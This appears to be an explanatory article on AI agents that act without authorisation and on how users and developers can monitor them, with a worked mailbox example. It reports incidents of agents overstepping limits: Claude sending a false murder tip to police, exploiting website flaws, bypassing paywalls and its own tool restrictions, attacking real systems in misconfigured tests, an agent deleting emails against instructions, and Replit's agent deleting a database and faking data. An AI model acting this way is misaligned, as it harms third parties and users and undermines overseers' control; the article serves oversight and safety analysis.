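The tip did little damage, because it ended up in the site's spam and never reached investigators. But nobody at the police department knew about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date as 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. Those 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to report it. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

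Two days later, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic flaw in a website's software to run commands on its server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- getting around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

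Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Park (2026) gives examples in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report. When a practice form wouldn't open, a model filled in the real one. When a scientific tool on a university's website returned an error, another model used a flaw in the site to run the calculation anyway. A user who saw only the result might conclude that the agent had done well under difficult conditions.

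The people in charge of these agents worked for Anthropic, which built the model, and they had a complete record of its actions. They missed the problem because nobody was reading that record at the time. Park explains that Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, far too many for anyone to follow live. It found most of the cases in a review of its logs that began in July. Anthropic discovered the workaround for the page-fetching tool on its own, but the operator of an outside web service that Claude had used also reported it.

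By then the activity had already ended. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring measures work. It also thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated which sites and actions were allowed. That fits Yang and colleagues' tests, in which agents stayed within limits once someone had written them down.

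### When nobody knows the setting has changed

Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, and it was connected to the open internet.

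Yue knew that she was moving her agent to a different mailbox and could have chosen to watch it more closely. The people running these tests had no such reason to increase their monitoring, because they believed the setting was the usual one. Claude had the same false information, so even a model that followed its instructions strictly might have attacked a real system as if it were part of the exercise.

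The mistake also took a long time to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 logs from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company came across a set of logs that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

### Where the cases differ

| | Yue's mailbox | Replit database | Police tip |
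|---|---|---|---|
| When someone noticed | During the deletions | On returning to the project | Up to 81 days later |
| Whether stopping worked | Not by phone, but at the computer | Too late | Too late |
| Who had to deal with it | The user | The user | The police |
| Damage | Over 200 deleted emails | Lost data, later recovered | A false tip in the spam |

In every case, the agent had enough access to do something nobody had authorised. Yue and Lemkin had both told their agents to hold back, but they relied on instructions alone. Neither agent seems to have lacked the skill for its task, so a test of ability might not have predicted what happened.

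The users had different amounts of warning. Lemkin had seen his agent break the same rule before. Yue's agent had given her weeks of encouraging results, though from an inbox that wasn't much like her own. Only her case clearly shows an agent failing after its user moved it to a new setting, and the link between the move and the failure relies on her explanation of the cause.

How soon someone noticed the damage depended partly on who it harmed. Yue and Lemkin lost their own data, so they had a strong reason to notice. The false tip did not harm Anthropic and went to a mailbox that Anthropic never sees. Users who check only what an agent has done for them could likewise miss harm to other people.

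The damage also has to be easy to notice. Yue caught the agent because it was deleting mail very quickly. At three messages a day, it would have taken more than two months to delete 200, and she might not have noticed any of them.

### What case reports cannot show

Yue's case shows that an agent can behave well for weeks and then ignore an instruction to wait. It can't show how often that happens, because nobody has counted the people who connected OpenClaw to a large mailbox and had no trouble. Zhang and colleagues could measure how often agents overstepped because they recorded every run, including the uneventful ones.

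Even with good records, the incident rate depends heavily on which logs one counts. After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million logs and found no other case as severe. Four incidents in 481 million logs is a rate of about one in 120 million. The rate in the original 141,000 logs, which contained three incidents, was one in 47,000, more than 2,500 times as high. Most of the 481 million logs came from work in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible, so the lower rate would be badly misleading for an agent with internet access.

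The wider search may also have missed some cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million logs with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but a method that detects only 47% of incidents would do the same about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would detect a different kind of incident.

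Ordinary users have no such logs to search, and the cases they publish, like the Reddit complaints, tend to be unusual. Losing control of an agent is more newsworthy when it happens to a director of AI safety than when it happens to an accountant. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) also concerned an unusual user, who was already blogging about his experiment.

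For the same reason, features that the published cases share aren't necessarily causes. Suppose ten people report that an agent deleted their mail, and eight of them had just moved the agent to a larger mailbox. Those reports alone can't show whether the move raised the risk, because that depends on how many of the agent's users made such a move. If 80,000 of its 100,000 users had, the risk was one in 10,000 with or without the move. If only 20,000 had, the risk was one in 2,500 for those who moved the agent and one in 40,000 for everyone else.

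## What users are told, and how to monitor an agent in a new setting

A user who wants to avoid such incidents can start with what the developer has published about the agent, but for most agents that isn't much. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for 45 facts about each, including eight about safety and testing. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%.

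To learn an agent's limits, a user needs tests of the agent itself, with its tools and permissions, as well as tests of the model inside it. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Even among the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had any published safety evaluation as agents, according to the project's website, MIT's *The AI Agent Index*.

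The audit also covered what users need for monitoring. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but none for four others that run on their own. With five agents, users had little chance to intervene between giving the instruction and getting the result.

Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, so they may have missed a stop button that a developer never described, or credited an agent with one that works badly. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

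### What three developers tell their users

The instructions for current products are more practical, and the table compares three of them. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* covers an agent that works with files, browsers and apps. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* covers a personal agent that can sort mail. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers a browser that ChatGPT Work operates on a remote computer.

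| | Claude Cowork | Gemini Spark | ChatGPT's cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not advised | Scheduled tasks that send messages, buy things or open sensitive files | Tasks and schedules that involve anything the user considers sensitive | Giving access to every website; pasting passwords into the chat |
| What to watch | Files or sites the user never mentioned; a task that keeps growing | Confirmation requests, and any task where a mistake could be a problem | Web addresses, screenshots, and signs of a wrong site or wrong information |
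| Approval needed | Permanently deleting files, except when Claude operates the screen directly | Sending messages, changing data, buying, submitting forms | Steps that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something |

Anthropic gives the most specific advice. It tells users to look for unexpected patterns rather than expect to validate every command, and to switch to manual approval when they use a tool, plugin or site for the first time, when the work involves sensitive accounts, or when mistakes would be hard to undo. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives the university's users much the same list, so the two are probably not independent evidence that the advice works.

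OpenAI also treats a new website as a reason for caution, so ChatGPT by default asks for permission before opening one. Neither rule applies when a familiar mail tool starts working on an unfamiliar mailbox, so the user has to notice that change without help.

Google's list is too broad to help anyone choose where to look. Google tells users to be "extra watchful" when Spark uses connected apps such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. That covers every use of Google's first example task for Spark, decluttering an inbox. Spark can also run 15 tasks at once, which is more than anyone can watch closely.

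Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives a more useful list. It names mistakes the agent may make, such as clicking the wrong button, ordering something without permission, putting the wrong quantity in a cart and reporting a task as done when it isn't. Users can check for each of these. But none of these instructions gives an error rate for any task, so users can't tell how often to expect such mistakes.

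### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates what developers must tell the people who use their systems, but many of its duties don't apply yet and some will never protect private users. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The Act defines "instructions for use" as information from the provider to the deployer, which leaves out private users. A lawyer is a deployer when an agent sorts their clients' mail, but not when it sorts their family's mail at home.

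Article 4 already requires providers and deployers of AI in general to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that organisations no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy. An employer could probably comply by running a course, even if it didn't make employees any better at spotting an agent's errors.

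The stricter duties cover only high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities, its limitations and how people should oversee it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that its overseers can understand those limits, avoid over-relying on it, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people. Together, these duties come close to what a user of any agent needs.

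The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead of tying the start to readiness. Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. An agent that sorts mail would normally fall outside both groups, but one that an employer used to filter job applications could fall into the first. As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not entitle someone with a personal mail agent to an account of the agent's limits, although consumer protection law still applies.

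Singapore's government addresses agents more directly in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026. The framework treats end users' responsibility as one of four areas that organisations should work on, through transparency and training. It is voluntary and written for organisations, so it again helps individuals at home only indirectly.

### A monitoring procedure

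The developers' advice and the research so far can be combined into nine steps. No study has tested the whole sequence, and the support for individual steps varies widely.

| Step | What it rests on | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| List what has changed | Incidents and engineering practice | A few minutes |
| Write down what the agent may not do | Experiments with coding agents | Some thought for each kind of task |
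| Grant the least access that suffices | Incidents and expert judgement | Time in the settings; some tasks become impossible |
| Try the agent on a copy or on reversible actions | Expert judgement and the decision model | A delay before the agent is of any use |
| Check early work for specific risks | Experiments on checking code and web answers | More time than any other step |
| Keep approval for irreversible actions | The decision model, experiments and usage records | A few interruptions |
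| Test that stopping works | One incident and expert judgement | A few minutes and an unfinished task |
| Widen freedom one task type at a time | Tests of agents and expert judgement | A longer period of checking |
| Tighten again after a change | Tests on redesigned websites and engineering practice | Repeating part of the trial |

The list of changes should cover the data, people, tools, permission settings and model. It should also include the size of the job, because Summer Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a smaller mailbox. The user can write what might go wrong beside each change and use these notes as a list of things to check.

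Written limits have the strongest experimental support of any step, since agents in Yang and colleagues' tests stopped proposing out-of-scope actions once each request stated its limits. The wording has to be specific. OpenAI warned users of its former ChatGPT agent against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." Vague permission also leads to errors in automated checks. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its check had let through and found that the check had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. A good limit therefore names the action and what it applies to, as in "don't delete, send or unsubscribe from anything, and don't touch messages from these five people."

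An agent can lose or ignore written limits, so for the most important ones, the user should also withhold the access the agent would need to break them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* recommends read-only connections and a dedicated folder. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: ask every time, read freely, take low-risk actions freely, and take all supported actions freely. Where an account has its own setting, the user can start a new mailbox at the strictest level and keep a looser level for an old one where the agent has proved reliable. Choosing a stricter level doesn't disconnect the account; the user has to do that separately.

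A trial on a copy protects the original, and labels that the user can remove in bulk give nearly the same protection in a live mailbox. A trial smaller than the real task can still be misleading, so at least one run should be as long as the real task, with read-only access so that the agent can't do any damage if it loses an instruction.

The early checks should be based on the list of risks. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, two thirds of the people who missed a silent defect had never tested a specific requirement. Searching the newsletter folder for every client's name is a specific check, and it is quicker than a generic one such as reading a sample of filed messages for anything odd.

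Approval prompts work best when they are rare. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected tool. If each message counts as one action, 60 new messages a day could produce 60 prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rarely stopped a dangerous command after that many prompts. If the agent asks only before sending, deleting or paying, users get few enough requests to read each one properly. This also puts the check before the action, as the decision model requires.

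Users should test how to stop the agent, because the obvious button may not do what they expect. In Google's agent, the Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the web browsing, and Gemini may carry on in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press the Stop button in Spark's text box. Users should run the test on whatever device they will have at hand, since Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. They should also know how to disconnect the account if neither button works.

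Users should give an agent more freedom one task type at a time, because agents do some tasks reliably and fail consistently at others. A good record with newsletters is a reason to stop checking newsletters, but it is little evidence of how well the agent replies to clients.

The last step is easy to forget because the setting can change while the user does nothing. In July 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, according to OpenAI's July version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. On 25 August, OpenAI let it handle sites that require a login, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI's current examples include updating records in accounting software, and a login lasts for later tasks until it expires. A user who relied in July on the browser being unable to get into their accounts could no longer do so a few weeks later.

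### From a test mailbox to a real one

This example of the procedure uses invented numbers. An agent has sorted a test mailbox of 100 messages for several weeks without a mistake. The user's real mailbox holds 12,000 messages, including 8,000 newsletters, and receives another 30 newsletters, 12 receipts and 18 messages from people each day.

The user first spends 5 minutes listing the changes. The new mailbox is 120 times as large as the test mailbox, real people write to it, and it contains unpaid bills. The user then spends 10 minutes writing the limits. The agent may add labels and archive newsletters and receipts, but it may not delete or send messages, unsubscribe, or answer invitations, and it must leave doubtful messages alone. The user spends another 10 minutes in the settings and gives the agent read-only access to start.

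Next, the user does a trial run on all 12,000 messages. The agent lists a suggested label for each message, or "leave" if it is unsure. The user then spends 10 minutes comparing the beginning of the list with the end. If "leave" stops appearing halfway through, although the later messages are no easier, the agent may have lost the instruction to use it.

The user then starts the agent labeling 200 messages, presses Stop on a phone after a few seconds, and counts how many labels appear afterward. The test takes 5 minutes. Once stopping works, the agent labels all the messages without archiving any.

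Now the user draws 300 messages at random from those labelled as newsletters and 100 from those labelled as receipts. Checking them takes 40 minutes, at 6 seconds each. All 300 newsletter labels are right, but three of the 100 messages labelled as receipts are unpaid bills. The whole trial has taken 80 minutes, and the user makes a different decision for each kind of work based on the results.

**Newsletters.** Suppose a misfiled message wastes 10.5 minutes if nobody notices and half a minute if the user catches it, and that the 6-second check catches every error. Checking then saves time only if the agent misfiles more than 1% of newsletters, because 0.1 / (10.5 − 0.5) = 0.01. By the 3/n rule, 300 correct results put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1%, so the user can let the agent archive newsletters without checking each one.

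Filing 30 newsletters a day by hand would take 5 minutes, at 10 seconds each. The best estimate of the agent's error rate is now 1 in 302. Errors at that rate would waste about 1 minute a day, so the agent would save about 4 minutes a day. The user recovers the 80 minutes after about 20 days, or after 43 if the true error rate is 1%. Someone who would use the agent for only a week would spend less time filing the newsletters by hand.

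**Receipts.** An unpaid bill in the archive is a more serious error. If missing one wastes 40 minutes more than catching it, checking is worth the time until the error rate is below 0.25%. The user adds an instruction to leave anything with an amount due in the inbox, which restarts the count of correct receipts. Stopping the checks would be justified after 1,200 correct receipts, which would take 100 days. Until then, checking takes 72 seconds a day and filing by hand would take 120, so the agent saves at most 48 seconds a day. Searching the receipts for "amount due" would be faster than checking each one, but it would miss bills with different wording.

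**Messages from people.** The user still reads these themselves, because checking whether the agent has overlooked an urgent message would mean reading all 18, just as they would without an agent.

**Deleting old newsletters.** The sample that justified unchecked archiving doesn't justify deletion. With an error rate of 1 in 302, about 26 of the 8,000 messages would not be newsletters, or 80 at the 1% bound. The user can still find those messages in the archive. Deleting everything would save some storage but could destroy a contract, so the user leaves the messages archived.

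The user then checks 20 random newsletters a week, which takes 2 minutes. If an unannounced update raised the error rate to 10%, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error 88% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, the chance would be only 33%, so the weekly sample mostly detects large failures. After an announced change to the model, the permissions or the mail connection, the user repeats the stop test and the check of 300 newsletters, which takes 35 minutes.

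### Who should carry the burden

Users could fairly object that they shouldn't have to do any of this. If a million people each spent 80 minutes on such a trial, the total would be 1.3 million hours, or about 670 years of full-time work, much of it spent discovering things the developer could have measured once. The developer also chooses the defaults. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a browser panel that starts in automatic approval mode, and the Cloud Security Alliance considers Cowork's default configuration unsafe.

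Anthropic nevertheless holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases and scheduled tasks. Google does the same for auto browse, although its own list of possible mistakes includes buying something without permission. A court might divide the liability differently than the companies do.

Google also calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" while using auto browse. But people in the experiments missed most of the dangerous commands and silent defects that researchers planted, which gives little reason to rely on monitoring. When Anthropic replaced routine prompts with an automated check, it similarly objected that prompts place "the review burden on users."

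Developers can do some things that users can't. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to measure prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The tester tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on, and never against three Claude models in auto mode. Repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent, so by the 3/n rule the last result is compatible with success in about 4% of scenarios. The tests also left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Even so, the drop from 19% to 5.8% came from a software change. Careful watching would be a poor substitute, because the planted text may be invisible to the user.

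The best reply to the objection is that only the user has some of the necessary knowledge. Staufer and colleagues make this point about HubSpot's agent builder, where the company can't foresee every way a business will use it and the business can't inspect the underlying model. In the mailbox example, no developer could know which messages are unpaid bills the user worries about, or that missing a message from a particular client would be a disaster. Better models might ask better questions, but the user would still have to answer them.

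That reply justifies only part of the procedure. Users have to state their limits and decide which mistakes matter. Developers could take over much of the rest by publishing error rates for common tasks, offering permissions as narrow as "label but don't delete", providing one button that stops everything, and telling users when an update changes what the agent can do. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps they found that voluntary reporting is insufficient and formal requirements may be needed.

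*Why You Shouldn’t Use Google’s Chrome “Auto Browse” Agentic AI* (2026) advises people not to enable auto browse or any similar agent, because it acts through their own accounts and credentials. This advice is sound for a bank account or a client's confidential files, where one mistake could outweigh years of saved time. It is harder to defend for newsletters, where the agent needs little access and the user can reverse what it does.
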